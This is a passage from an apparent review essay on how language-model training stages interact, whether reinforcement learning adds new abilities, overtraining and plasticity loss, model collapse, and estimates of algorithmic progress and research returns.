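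However, fine-tuning can limit what a model gains from later reinforcement learning. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) pretrained a model with 1 billion parameters on 50 billion tokens and tried reinforcement learning on copies saved along the way. After only 4 billion tokens of pretraining, reinforcement learning raised the model's score on grade-school word problems from about 2% to about 18%. From 10 billion tokens onwards, reinforcement learning alone gave about the same first-attempt score as the usual sequence of fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning. But when the model had 32 attempts at each problem, reinforcement learning alone increased the number of problems it solved at least once, whereas reinforcement learning after fine-tuning reduced that number.

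This comes close to showing that order matters in Page's sense, though Bansal and colleagues compared fine-tuning first with no fine-tuning, and did not reverse the two stages. They also ran both stages at once, averaging the two sets of weight changes at every step. Among the methods that used one worked solution per problem, this combined method solved the most problems within 32 attempts.

Shen and colleagues, by contrast, found that early reinforcement learning gave their weakly pretrained chess models little benefit. The two results are compatible because Bansal and colleagues ran reinforcement learning until the model stopped improving, whereas Shen and colleagues asked how best to allocate a fixed budget. For their model with 20 million parameters, the best share for reinforcement learning was 5% of a small budget and 32% of a large one.

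### Does reinforcement learning add abilities?

If reinforcement learning only makes a model more reliable at what it can already do, then pretraining sets a ceiling on everything that follows. Researchers test this with pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. For a problem that it solves with probability p on each attempt,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose a model has a 2% chance of solving each of two problems. Its pass@1 is 2%, but its pass@256 is over 99%. Reinforcement learning then raises its chance on the first problem to 80% and cuts its chance on the second to zero. Its pass@1 rises to 40%, but its pass@256 drops to 50%.

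Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models of up to 32 billion parameters before and after reinforcement learning, using mathematics, programming and problems with images. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the original models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a science and maths benchmark, the original 32-billion-parameter model led by about 9 percentage points at 128 attempts. In one training run, the share of training problems solved in one attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved within 256 attempts fell. The original models were also quite likely to write the solutions that the trained models produced.

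One objection is that a model with hundreds of attempts can guess a right answer despite bad reasoning. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) proposes counting an attempt only if both the reasoning and the answer are correct, and argues that reinforcement learning looks better by that measure. Yue and colleagues had checked some of the reasoning by hand. Of the 25 hardest grade-school problems that the original model solved, 24 had at least one properly reasoned solution, compared with 23 of 25 for the trained model. Guessing cannot explain much of the result on those problems, and it is even less likely in programming, where an answer has to pass a series of tests.

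A second objection is that the training runs were too short. In *The Invisible Leash?*, Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) included models from ProRL, an unusually long reinforcement learning project at NVIDIA, in their tests. They gave each model between 1,024 and 16,384 attempts per question and compared which questions it could solve before and after training.

| Model | Solved before and after | Newly solved | No longer solved | Solved neither time |
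|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL-1.5B-v2 | 2,388 | 48 | 175 | 793 |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | 2,685 | 26 | 86 | 607 |
| Nemotron-1-14B | 2,418 | 8 | 23 | 501 |
| Phi4-Reason-Plus-14B | 2,474 | 16 | 23 | 437 |

For every model, the questions it could solve only before training outnumbered those it could solve only after, but both groups were small compared with the questions it could solve both before and after. Training sometimes made a model so much more reliable on those questions that, for its users, the change was close to a new ability. On a set of graph-colouring puzzles, a ProRL model got 96% right at the first attempt, compared with 12% before training, although both versions solved every puzzle when given 2,048 attempts.

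ProRL's gains levelled off after about 3,000 training steps, so the model may have reached its limit. *BroRL* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) continued training the stalled model with 512 answers to each problem at every step instead of 16, and the model's maths scores began rising again. This is probably because more attempts produce more of the rare solutions. If a good solution has a 1% chance of appearing in each attempt, 16 attempts will miss it 85% of the time, and 512 will miss it less than 1% of the time. Training cannot reward a solution that never appears, and rewarding other solutions may make it rarer still. At least part of the apparent limit therefore came from the training method.

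*RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) provides the clearest case of a new ability. Sun and colleagues invented a programming language based on an old online game and wrote puzzles in it, so no model could have seen them in pretraining. A model with 4 billion parameters solved none of the test puzzles in 128 attempts each. Ordinary reinforcement learning failed because there was no success to reward. The researchers then gave partial credit for each test that a program passed, and later switched to rewarding only complete solutions. For about 450 more steps, the model solved fewer than 1% of the puzzles. Then its score rose sharply, ending at 100%. Anyone who had stopped at step 400 would have concluded that the model could not learn the task. The same methods worked less well on other problems that required an unfamiliar kind of solution.

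*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) argues that a falling pass@256 can hide real learning. Training usually involves about eight attempts per problem. If one succeeds, the model's chance of success per attempt is probably around 1/8, so its chance of solving the problem at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256) is already almost exactly 100%. More practice on that problem can't raise pass@256 any further, but it can eliminate rare solutions to other problems. This is a good explanation for the losses, but they are still real. In the paper's own run, training from the fifth to the twentieth pass through the data raised pass@1 on two hard maths benchmarks from 37.3% to 37.7% and cut pass@256 from 75.2% to 70.6%. During training, the model became able to solve some problems that the original model had failed 256 times, but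 it stopped solving a larger number that the original had solved. When the model was trained only on problems with no successes yet, pass@256 on difficult benchmarks rose above the original model's.

Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of problems. Zhang and colleagues pretrained models on problems with 2 to 10 operations. Reinforcement learning never raised pass@128 on problems of that length, which the models could already solve nearly always within 128 attempts. It raised pass@128 on problems with more than 10 operations by up to 42% when the training problems had 11 to 14, slightly more than the models had seen in pretraining. Yue and colleagues used standard maths and programming tests, which pretraining covers heavily, so the models had less left to learn. Reinforcement learning may add more when models use tools. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026)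 found that it did not expand what models could do in pure reasoning, but clearly did in tasks that required several searches, each depending on the last.

*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) found that training is also most likely to make a model lose the ability to solve problems that it originally solved only rarely. On hard chess puzzles, Shen and colleagues found that reinforcement learning brought out correct moves to which the model had assigned a probability below 5%, but also strengthened its preference for wrong ones. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) worked around this problem by having a teacher help with problems near the limit of the model's ability before switching to reinforcement learning. Pass@256 rose, but some of the new ability presumably came from the teacher.

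Earlier training therefore doesn't set a strict ceiling on what later training can achieve. As Wu and colleagues point out, a language model gives every possible answer at least a tiny probability, so training never adds an answer that was strictly impossible before. But it can make a solution that was too rare to be useful common enough to use, as the invented puzzles show. In most of the experiments, though, training mainly made existing abilities more reliable. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) adds some evidence for this from inside a model. It found that training changed what the model wrote without reshaping how it internally represented errors in arithmetic.

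### When more training makes a model harder to change

Developers often pretrain a model on far more text than the usual rule of about 20 tokens per parameter suggests, because its scores keep improving. Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, showed that this extra pretraining can make a model worse after fine-tuning. They took copies of OLMo-1B, an open model with about 1 billion parameters, from different points in its pretraining and fine-tuned each to follow instructions. Before fine-tuning, the copy that had seen 3 trillion tokens was better than the one that had seen 2.3 trillion. Afterwards, it was more than 2% worse on several standard benchmarks, and no better than a copy with half as much pretraining.

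The cause seems to be that longer pretraining makes a model more fragile. Springer and colleagues trained much smaller models from scratch and added random noise to their weights. The same amount of noise did more damage to models with longer pretraining. Early on, a model improves faster than it becomes fragile, so extra pretraining helps. Later, it becomes fragile faster than it improves, so extra pretraining hurts. Gentler fine-tuning reduces the damage, but the model also learns less.

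This seems to contradict Shen and colleagues, whose models gained more from reinforcement learning the longer they were pretrained. But their maths model was trained on at most 200 tokens per parameter, while OLMo-1B was trained on about 3,000. Springer and colleagues also found no harm in 7-billion-parameter OLMo models pretrained on up to 3 trillion tokens, and they did not test reinforcement learning. The problem could still matter for small commercial models such as Llama 3 8B, which Meta trained on 15 trillion tokens, almost 1,900 per parameter.

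Something similar happens in robotics, where training sets are smaller. In *Beyond Validation Loss* (2026), a version of a robot's control program saved earlier in pretraining often did better after reinforcement learning than the final version. Late in pretraining, the program fitted its particular training examples more and more closely and its behaviour became less varied, which left reinforcement learning less to build on.

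Apart from forgetting what it has learned, a network can also lose plasticity, the ability to learn new things. Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, trained transformers on eight languages in turn, with 5 billion tokens of each, and repeated the cycle up to 48 times. After each cycle, they measured how quickly a fresh copy of the model learned Vietnamese. Models with 5 million and 12 million parameters learned it more slowly after the first cycle. A model with 83 million parameters got worse only after the seventh. The largest, with 314 million, at first improved by more than 1.5%, presumably because the other languages helped, but it too eventually began to decline.

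Larger models lost plasticity later, but the delay grew more slowly than their size. Models also lost plasticity when the languages were mixed together throughout training, so sudden changes in the training data are not the only cause. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues expect even large language models to lose plasticity eventually, though that is a long extrapolation from 314 million parameters. The loss would matter most for a system that kept learning for years without being retrained from scratch.

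### Would a second run end in the same place?

A random seed sets a network's initial weights and the order in which it sees the training data, so two runs of the same program with different seeds produce different weights. *PolyPythias* (2025) tested how much the seed matters by adding 45 pretraining runs to Pythia, an existing family of small language models, for a total of ten seeds at each of five sizes. It compared the models' performance on tasks, their internal representations, and how their weights changed during training. With some exceptions, the runs were similar in all three respects.

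This is good evidence against equilibrium dependence on the seed, at least for pretraining in small models. It does not cover other data or a different order of stages. Reinforcement learning seems less stable when a model is barely capable enough to benefit from it. When Bansal and colleagues started it from copies that had been trained on between 4 billion and 10 billion tokens, some seeds led to large gains and others to none. Luck matters more at that point because the first few successes determine what the model is trained on next.

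### What passes from model to model

A developer can avoid all the constraints in an old model's weights by starting a new model from random weights, but the new model may still learn from the old one's writing. Yue and colleagues studied distillation, which trains a model on the answers of a stronger "teacher" model. A 7-billion-parameter maths model trained on answers from DeepSeek-R1 solved clearly more problems than the original model, however many attempts each was allowed. Reinforcement learning had mostly failed to produce such a gain. Distillation can therefore give a small model solutions that it would hardly ever have found by itself.

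The variety of the examples matters as well as their quality. When Bansal and colleagues fine-tuned on about 23 correct solutions per problem instead of one, their model solved more problems within 32 attempts than it did after reinforcement learning. A student model that sees only one way to solve each problem may pick up the teacher's habits along with its skill.

A model can pass some traits to another through data that seem unrelated to them. Cloud and colleagues reported this effect, called subliminal learning, in 2025. They told a teacher model that it was obsessed with cats and had it continue lists of numbers. A student model fine-tuned on the numbers sometimes showed a preference for cats too, although the data never mentioned them. The effect appeared in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models and in small open models from Alibaba and Google. However, *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*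 (2026) attributes it to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones. If so, the effect may not occur when a developer trains all of a model's weights. OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so it is hard to tell whether this explanation applies to the GPT models.

The best-known worry about inheritance is model collapse. Suppose each generation of a model trains only on text from the one before. Rare words and facts sometimes fail to appear in the sample, so the next generation never learns them, and every generation adds errors of its own. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) works this out for a simple statistical model that fits a straight-line relationship. After n generations in which new synthetic data replace the old data, the error is

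n × σ²d / (T − d − 1)

Here σ² is the amount of noise in the data, d the number of input variables, and T the number of examples in each generation. With σ² = 1, d = 100 and T = 1,101, each generation adds 0.1, so the error reaches 1 after ten generations and keeps growing. If every generation instead trains on all the data so far, including the original real data, the newest batch at generation n is 1/n of the total, and the error it adds shrinks in proportion to 1/n². The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … never exceeds 1.65, so in this example the error stays below 0.17. In experiments with larger generative models, accumulating real and synthetic data also stopped collapse.

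*Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) describes a remedy besides keeping all the old data, in which developers add a small proportion of synthetic text to the original real data each time. Checking the model's output can also help in principle. Reinforcement learning also trains a model on its own output, but a proof checker or a set of program tests adds information that the model did not have. Collapse is therefore a danger mainly for developers who discard real data or cannot tell it from synthetic data. Telling them apart will get harder as AI writes more of the internet.

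### What a fresh start removes

Retraining from scratch eliminates fragile weights and restores plasticity and whatever reinforcement learning removed. These constraints are therefore temporary, and they affect the field as a whole only if developers keep building on the same weights. But starting again is expensive, so a company may release several models from one pretraining run, and all of them will share that run's gaps.

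Other constraints come from training data and methods rather than the weights, so they persist even when a developer trains a new model from scratch. The PolyPythias runs produced similar models because they followed the same recipe, and a developer who retrains on the same data will probably reproduce the same weaknesses. Developers also carry over their software and the customary order of training stages. Bansal and colleagues think some supposed limits of reinforcement learning are side effects of always doing fine-tuning first.

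Developers can keep using a poor training recipe because their evaluations don't reveal its flaws. A developer who reports only pass@1 will not notice that a model can no longer solve some problems, however many attempts it gets. One who tested OLMo-1B only before fine-tuning would have kept extending its pretraining, because those scores kept rising. Zhang and colleagues' experiment suggests that a gap in the data can take little data to fill, since 1% of the pretraining mix was enough. But developers have to notice the gap first, which is unlikely if their benchmarks leave out the same subject.

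## How new algorithms depend on earlier ones and on computing power

A developer who retrains from scratch discards the old model's weights but keeps the training methods, and those methods have improved a great deal over the years. Researchers usually measure an improvement as a compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which a better method cuts the compute needed to reach a given performance:

compute-equivalent gain = compute needed with the old method / compute needed with the new method

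*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) calculates how much the transformer reduced training compute, using figures from the 2017 paper that introduced it. In one comparison of translation systems, the best earlier system took 7.7 × 10^19 FLOP to train, and a transformer did at least as well with 3.3 × 10^18, a reduction by a factor of about 23. In another, a larger transformer used 2.3 × 10^19 FLOP to match a system that had taken 1.2 × 10^21, a reduction by a factor of about 52. The reduction was larger where the systems used more compute. The two comparisons differed in other ways too, but later experiments suggest that the amount of compute was an important reason.

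### The earlier picture of steady progress

The best-known estimate for the whole field is by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They collected results for about 230 language models published between 2012 and 2023 and fitted a scaling law that also depends on the year:

L = E + A / (N e^(at))^α + B / (D e^(bt))^β

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, t is the time in years since a reference date, and the other letters are constants. As methods improve, a model performs as if it had more parameters (N e^(at)) and had been trained on more tokens (D e^(bt)). Compute is roughly proportional to N × D, so better methods multiply effective compute by e^(a+b) each year.

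The fit implied that the compute needed to reach a given loss had halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. At that rate, better methods would have reduced the compute needed by a factor of about 22,000 between 2014 and 2023. Training compute grew about a millionfold over the same years, so developers got more of their improvement from using more compute than from better methods.

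Ho and colleagues warned that the 22,000-fold figure was a naive extrapolation and that they had not observed even a 10,000-fold gain in their data. Their formula also assumes that an improvement helps small and large models by the same factor. Under this formula, the field accumulates inventions at a steady pace, and anyone can get the full benefit at any budget.

### Taking a transformer apart

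In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to identify which inventions account for total algorithmic progress. They built a small modern transformer with 3.6 million parameters, swapped individual parts for older or alternative ones, and compared how much compute each version needed to reach the same loss.

| Improvement | Compute-equivalent gain |
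|---|---|
| Rescaling the numbers before each layer's calculation instead of after it | 1.87 |
| AdamW, a newer rule for adjusting weights, instead of plain gradient descent | 1.67 |
| A newer way of marking word order (rotary encoding) | 1.44 |
| A newer formula for the network's units (SwiGLU) | 1.17 |
| Different schedules for the size of weight adjustments | Under 1.05 |

Gundlach and colleagues found that no single change doubled efficiency, and that changes made together produced a smaller gain than the product of their separate gains. They put four older parts back into a modern transformer at once to imitate one from around 2017. Multiplying the separate gains implied that the modern version would be 3.55 times as efficient as the imitation, but it was only 1.33 times as efficient. When they compared the modern transformer with an LSTM, an older recurrent network, the same method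 predicted a 21.7-fold gain, and the measured gain was 7.9-fold.

Their explanation is that the parts of a modern system suit one another. A Model T engine would probably work worse in a modern car than it did in a Model T, so anyone who judged the modern engine by this swap would overestimate its contribution. If so, the value of an algorithm depends on what the field has already adopted. The size of the effect is uncertain, because the 1.33 comes from curves fitted to many runs, while a comparison of individual runs gave 2.7, much closer to the predicted 3.55.

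Small improvements like these cannot explain a 22,000-fold gain. Gundlach and colleagues multiplied their 7.9-fold figure by rough estimates from other research for better data (3), better ways of splitting text into tokens (1.6), and mixture-of-experts designs (2), which use only part of the network for each token. The product was about 76.

They found a possible explanation for the rest when they trained both designs at a range of sizes. The transformers had between 1.6 million and 29 million parameters, the LSTMs had up to 20.5 million, and all learned from the same collection of web text. For each design, the researchers fitted the formula

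L = 1.9 + kC^(−a)

The exponent a was 0.093 for the modern transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM, so the transformer's error falls faster as compute rises. To match a transformer trained with compute C, an LSTM needs compute proportional to C^(0.093/0.067), or C^1.39. The transformer's gain therefore grows in proportion to C^0.39, or about 2.4-fold for each tenfold increase in C. The gain was 7.9 at a loss that both designs reached easily and 29 at a lower loss. Extrapolating to the compute typical of 2017 gives a gain of about 77.

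The imitation 2017 transformer had an exponent of 0.089, close to that of the modern transformer. The difference is so small that a ten-million-fold increase in compute would only about double the modern version's advantage. The same increase would multiply the transformer's advantage over the LSTM by about 500.

Gundlach and colleagues extended the curves to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, their figure for a typical notable model in 2023. At that scale, switching from LSTMs to early transformers gave a 352-fold gain. Correcting an early scaling law, which had led developers to make models too large for their training data, gave a further 3.7-fold gain, and everything else gave a 2.6-fold gain. Multiplied together, these come to about 3,360-fold. The first two changes accounted for 88% of the progress on a logarithmic scale, and both become more valuable as developers use more compute. For someone training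 with only 10^16 FLOP, total progress might be just 20-fold, less than the 32-fold gain that Gundlach and colleagues attribute to hardware over ten years.

The paper compares its total gain of 3,360 times with the earlier estimate of 22,000 and concludes that a factor of 6.5 is unexplained. But its total covers eleven years, and efficiency that doubles every eight months rises about 93,000 times (2^16.5) in that period. Over equal periods, the unexplained factor is about 28. The experiments therefore explain much of the earlier estimate, but less than the paper's comparison suggests.

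### Better than what?

If a method's advantage grows with compute, the measured rate of progress depends on which older method serves as the reference. Suppose a developer trains a mixture-of-experts transformer every year, each time with ten times as much compute and otherwise in exactly the same way. The numbers in this example are invented:

| Year | Training compute (FLOP) | Gain over an LSTM | Gain over a standard transformer |
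|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10^20 | 20 | 2 |
| 2 | 10^21 | 50 | 2 |
| 3 | 10^22 | 125 | 2 |

Even when nobody has invented a new algorithm since the first year, algorithms can seem to improve 2.5-fold a year when measured against the LSTM, but not at all when measured against the standard transformer. Both measurements are correct. Using historical growth in compute, Gundlach and colleagues calculate that the same series of models improves by 63% a year relative to the LSTM and 0% relative to the transformer.

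A forecaster could be right that the gain over LSTMs will keep rising but wrong to expect better methods, because no developer is choosing between a new model and an LSTM. This kind of progress would also stop if training compute stopped growing. Recent data can hardly show this, because compute has kept rising. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, training compute for the most compute-intensive models has grown about fivefold a year. Forecasters who regress progress on calendar years can therefore mistake gains from running old ideas on more chips for gains from new ideas.

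The share of past progress that was of this kind is uncertain because the experiments were tiny. The final runs took three days on eight graphics cards, and the largest LSTM used about 10^17 FLOP, so the 2023 figures extrapolate its curve by about five powers of ten. When Gundlach and colleagues varied the difference between the two exponents by 25% in either direction, holding the measured loss at 10^16 FLOP fixed, the total gain ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. The two changes that depend on compute still accounted for most of it. The total is a rough guess, but the conclusion that a few such changes account for most of the gain is more secure.

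The LSTM may also have been at a disadvantage because researchers have spent years learning how to scale transformers and have published very little about scaling LSTMs. Better settings might narrow the gap. The redesigned xLSTM did better than transformers at equal compute in much larger tests, which suggests that the weakness lies in the old LSTM rather than in recurrent networks as a whole. However, the experiments used passages of only 128 tokens, and transformers may have a larger advantage on longer texts.

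Some of the gains assumed to be fixed may also grow with compute. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) cites two studies of mixture-of-experts designs. One estimated a 7-fold gain at 10^22 FLOP and the other a 20-fold gain at 10^20 FLOP, whereas Gundlach and colleagues assumed a constant 2-fold gain. Both studies found that the gain rises with compute, but their estimates of how fast differ.

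### Why other estimates differ

A model's loss on ordinary text says little about how well it answers hard questions, and estimates based on benchmarks tend to be higher. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, used MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, to compare 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They fitted

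ln(y / (1 − y)) = constant + β log C + period effect + company effect + model effect

Here y is the model's score. The period effect captures methods that the whole field shares, the company effect captures a developer's own techniques, and the model effect is whatever remains.

Shared progress raised efficiency 7.5-fold between the first and last periods, whose midpoints are about 19 months apart, or roughly 3.5-fold a year. But the compute behind the top-scoring model rose nearly 5,000-fold, and Mertens and colleagues attribute 80 to 90% of frontier performance to compute. Better methods had a larger effect on small models. Among major developers, the compute needed to reach a fixed low score fell 50-fold, with shared progress and company techniques contributing about equally.

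Companies differ widely in how efficiently they use compute. Compared with small developers, DeepSeek was 2.3 times as efficient and Microsoft about 60 times. Individual models differ nearly as much. After the regression removes differences between companies and periods, a model at the 90th percentile is still 41 times as efficient as one at the 10th, a gap equal to about three years of shared progress. Some of this gap may come from tuning models for particular subjects, because it was 186-fold on a mathematics benchmark.

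Company effects can also include help from other models. Microsoft is known for small models trained partly on text generated by stronger models, and the regression counts only the compute used to train the small model. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) gives the example of DistilBERT, a compressed version of an earlier language model that kept 97% of the original's performance with only 3% of its training compute. This is a very direct form of cumulative progress, because the saving was possible only after someone had trained the original.

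The capability index that Ho and colleagues built by joining benchmarks gives a still higher rate. They assumed that a model's capability equals k log F + b, where F is its training compute, k is the benefit of more compute, and b is the quality of its methods and data. To separate k from b, they estimated k within families of Meta's Llama models, because models in a family share a training recipe. The average k was 0.168, and b rose by 0.297 a year among leading models, so efficiency grew each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6.

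This calculation is very sensitive to k, which appears in the denominator of an exponent. The Llama 2 models alone imply a gain of about 4 a year and the Llama 3.1 models about 20, and the full range is 1 to 50. When Ho and colleagues looked at the models with the best methods instead of those with the highest capability, the central estimate rose to 9. They also assumed that gains are the same at every level of compute, because they had too little data to test this.

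Retraining old systems avoids some of these problems. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, combined a public training recipe from each year between 2019 and 2025 with a public dataset from each year, and tested the resulting models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. With up to 10^19 FLOP, newer data gave a 12-fold gain in efficiency and newer recipes a 3.7-fold gain. If these gains multiplied, the total would be 44-fold. Here too, the combined gain was smaller, at 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over six years.

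The table puts the estimates on a common yearly basis.

| Estimate | Gain per year | Measure of performance | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | 1.6 | Ten easy benchmarks | Small training runs |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2.1 | Loss | Small training runs, extrapolated |
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | 2.8 | Loss | Regression on published models |
| Mertens and colleagues | 3.5 (shared progress only) | One hard benchmark | Regression on published models |
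| Ho and colleagues (2025) | 6 (range 1 to 50) | Capability index | Published models, with k from Llama |

The studies' results differ partly because they count different things. Gundlach and colleagues did not test new datasets, but better data can raise benchmark scores without any change to the algorithm. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) reports that NVIDIA trained models with 8 billion parameters on a trillion tokens from different web collections. The average score ranged from 53.2 to 60.1 depending on the collection, a bigger difference than the paper's own new network component made. So data matters in runs thousands of times larger than Patel and Han's. Their recipes may still be more valuable than a 3.7-fold gain implies, because many improvements since 2019 stopped large training runs from failing, a benefit that cannot be measured in a small run.

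Regressions on published models have a different weakness, because developers choose how much compute and data to use after learning how good their methods are. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, showed how this can distort the 2024 estimate. If developers with better methods need less data to beat their rivals, the regression underestimates the value of data and attributes too much of the improvement to the passage of time. If the developers with the most data also have the best methods, the error goes the other way.

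There is some evidence that the estimate is too high. The exponent β, which measures how fast error falls with more data, was about 0.04 in the 2024 fit, compared with about 0.37 in experiments that held the algorithm fixed. The estimated rate of progress is inversely proportional to β, so Whitfill's first approximation is that the estimate is about nine times too high. But the difference in β may have other causes. The 2024 paper attributed it to the sizes of the models in its dataset.

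Epoch AI nevertheless estimates that software progress is around 10-fold a year, with an 80% range of 2-fold to 50-fold, after accounting for reinforcement learning and other training after pretraining. That may well be right for the total compute needed to train a model to a given level of ability, including reductions from better data and from copying stronger models. The experiments provide much less support for a rate that high from algorithms alone at a fixed amount of compute.

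### Later ideas in a 1989 network

Researchers can test the value of new ideas simply by adding them to an old system without giving it more data or a larger network. Yann LeCun and colleagues trained LeNet, the 1989 forerunner of AlexNet, to read handwritten digits. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy rebuilt it in 2022. The original images had been lost, so he shrank similar ones from a later collection and used the same number of training examples as in 1989.

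| Version | Errors on 2,007 test digits |
|---|---|
| Rebuilt 1989 network | 82 |
| Newer measure of error during training | 87 |
| Also AdamW | 72 |
| Also training on slightly shifted copies of the images | 43 |
| Also dropout (switching off random units in training) and simpler units | 32 |
| 1989 methods with seven times the data | 54 |
| All the newer methods with seven times the data | 24 |

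Thirty-three years of ideas removed about 60% of the errors without new images or a larger network. But they required more compute, because the improved network had to go through the data more times. Training would have taken nearly twelve days on the 1989 workstation instead of three.

The benefits of the new ideas and the extra data partly overlapped. More data removed 28 errors from the old network but only 8 from the improved one, and a difference of 8 may be partly due to chance. The overlap makes sense because shifting the images and switching off units both help a network that has too few examples. Other modern ideas did not help at this size. A tiny transformer for images did worse than the old design, and some now-standard techniques matter only in much larger networks.

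Karpathy also knew which ideas to try, because thousands of researchers had already tested them on faster machines. At twelve days per run, someone with the 1989 workstation could have tried about 30 versions a year. Karpathy's laptop repeated the original three-day training in 90 seconds. Old hardware could run most of the later ideas, but finding them on it would have been very slow.

In some fields, better algorithms have improved results about as much as better hardware has. The 2024 paper by Ho and colleagues describes an experiment on SAT solvers, programs that look for a way to satisfy a set of logical conditions. Solvers from 2019 running on computers from around 1999 solved about as many problems as solvers from the early 2000s did on 2019 computers. SAT solvers do not need huge training datasets, so a better algorithm could improve results immediately.

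### What had to come first

Today's language models depend on backpropagation, large datasets, graphics chips, attention and large-scale pretraining. These became important in roughly that order, but people thought of them in a different one. Schmidhuber's *Deep Learning* (2020), a participant's history of the field, dates the first very deep network based on self-supervised pretraining to 1991. The idea of pretraining therefore did not depend on web-scale data, graphics chips or the transformer, though its success required far more data and compute.

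Backpropagation comes closest to being strictly necessary. Without it, a program could find each weight's effect on the error by changing one weight at a time and running the network again, but AlexNet, which has 60 million weights, would need 60 million runs to adjust them once. Backpropagation finds all the effects with about as much computation as a few runs. Very large neural networks probably would not have been developed without it or something very similar.

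Pretraining needs a vast amount of text, but it doesn't need hand-labelled data like ImageNet's photographs, because the next word in the text serves as the label. ImageNet came first, though, and persuaded researchers that neural networks worked. Newer methods can have their own data requirements. *Latent Feedback Is a Compute and Data Amplifier* (2026) tests a technique that spends extra computation on a limited stock of text. The technique saved compute at every budget tested only when there were more than about 75 unique tokens of text per model parameter. Someone with a large model and a small dataset could have concluded that it was worthless.

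Cheap parallel arithmetic was also necessary. An ordinary processor performing 100 billion operations a second would take about 30 million years to complete 10^26 FLOP, and even a million of them would take about 30 years. Video game chips happened to provide that arithmetic first, but other hardware could have.

Attention is harder to classify, because later recurrent designs such as xLSTM do well without it. The transformer did save time for developers who had only the old LSTM. LSTMs would have needed about 77 times the compute to match the transformers of 2017, according to Gundlach and colleagues' figures. If compute grew fivefold a year, developers would have reached that level a little under three years later. For the transformers of 2023, the extrapolated gain is 352-fold, which gives a delay of more than three and a half years. These delays could be too long, because they assume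 that nobody would have found another improvement in the meantime, or too short, because they ignore how poorly LSTMs use parallel chips.

Researchers disagree about whether inventions like the transformer need a lot of compute to discover. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* argues that DeepSeek's most useful innovations work best at scale. A reply on the forum LessWrong objects that the three largest advances the paper identifies were all first developed at tiny scale. Both can be right, because an idea can take little compute to invent but a lot to recognise as good. In Sanderson and colleagues' small experiments, techniques that they expected to help at scale made the smallest models worse, but the gap with the baseline closed as the models grew. Researchers with little compute could therefore reasonably have rejected these techniques.

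More computing power makes such ideas easier to notice. Forethought argues that if nobody had discovered the transformer by 2026, even a badly built one would now beat an LSTM by so much that its value would be obvious. If so, the transformer is another idea that scarce computing power could have delayed but probably not prevented.

Reinforcement learning on language models depends more directly on the earlier steps, because it needs some successes to reward. *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (Millidge, 2025) argues that this training began to work partly because pretrained models had become good enough to earn some reward from the start. Partial credit can help on particular tasks, but on most hard mathematics and programming problems, a network with random weights would almost never produce a correct answer, so pretraining or some other source of initial skill had to come first.

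## Whether research gets harder as knowledge accumulates

Past discoveries give researchers new tools but leave them less to discover. Today's computers, for example, let researchers test far more ideas than they could in the 1980s. But researchers tend to find the easiest improvements first, and a field can gain from switching to a particular training method only once. Newcomers also have more to learn before they can contribute. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017) cites evidence that inventors now get their first patent at an older age and work in larger teams.

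### The research production equation

Economists usually combine these effects in one equation:

dA/dt = d × E^λ × A^(1−β)

A is the efficiency of a technology, such as the number of transistors on a chip, and dA/dt is how much A rises per year. E is research effort, and the d on the right is a constant that sets the overall pace. The exponent λ measures how well people can do research in parallel. Doubling the number of researchers doubles this year's progress if λ is 1, but raises it by only 41% if λ is 0.5, perhaps because the researchers duplicate each other's work.

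The exponent β measures the net effect of existing knowledge. If β is 0, a fixed number of researchers can keep A growing by the same percentage every year. If β is between 0 and 1, knowledge helps them add more to A each year, but the percentage growth falls. If β is above 1, the amount they add each year also shrinks.

Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of A, which we can call G:

G = d × E^λ × A^(−β)

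If effort grows at a steady rate g, it pushes G up at the rate λg, while the growth of A pulls G down at the rate βG. G therefore rises when it is below λg/β, falls when it is above, and settles at

G = λg/β = rg, where r = λ/β

The ratio r is the returns to research, the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research input.

Suppose λ is 0.6 and β is 0.4, so r is 1.5, and effort doubles every two years. Efficiency then doubles 1.5 times every two years, or once every 16 months. If funders freeze research effort, efficiency keeps rising, but each doubling takes 2^0.4 (about 1.32) times as long as the one before. The next three doublings take about 18, 24 and 32 months.

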